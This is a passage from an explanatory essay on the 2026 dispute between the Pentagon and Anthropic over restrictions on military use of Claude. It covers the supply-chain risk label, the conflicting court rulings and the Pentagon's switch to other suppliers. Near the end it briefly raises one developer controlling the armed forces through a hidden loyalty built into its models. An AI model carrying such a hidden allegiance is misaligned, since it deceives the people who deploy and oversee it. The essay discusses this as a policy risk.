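Defense Secretary Hegseth responded on February 27 by ordering the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label lets the government exclude companies that might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The war with Iran began the next day, and US forces reportedly used Claude through Maven anyway. Anthropic's restrictions did not cover targeting in which people approve each strike, so the dispute did not test whether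 a supplier could stop an operation.

The case for the Pentagon's demand is much the same as the case for civilians' right to be wrong. Voters elect a president, not Anthropic, to decide how the country fights. But a company may normally decide what it sells, and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was lawful, so the clause would offer little protection in a self-coup.

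The government took its own business elsewhere, and a federal judge in California noted in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that Hegseth had also told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Even a firm that used Claude only to answer customers' questions could have lost its defense work. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of retired senior officers and former service secretaries, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

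Anthropic sued in two courts under different statutes, and the results conflict. On August 27 the California court struck down the supply-chain label. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's action two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court probably would.

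At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A government could apply the same reasoning to machines designed to reject unlawful orders, treating the built-in refusal as a defect and blacklisting the company responsible. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, so other suppliers have good reason to avoid a similar dispute.

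The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to provide AI on classified networks, and that in September officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the department would never again depend on a single model. Using several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, makes it harder for one developer to control the armed forces through a hidden loyalty in its models, but it also helps a president do without a supplier that refuses.

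The Pentagon took more than six months to switch away from Claude, so a supplier that withdrew its model without warning could cause real disruption. But Anthropic did not withdraw Claude without warning, and the Pentagon required it to keep providing the model for up to six months. A company that wanted to cut off its model during a self-coup might have no technical way to do so on a classified network, and might not know what the military was using the model for.
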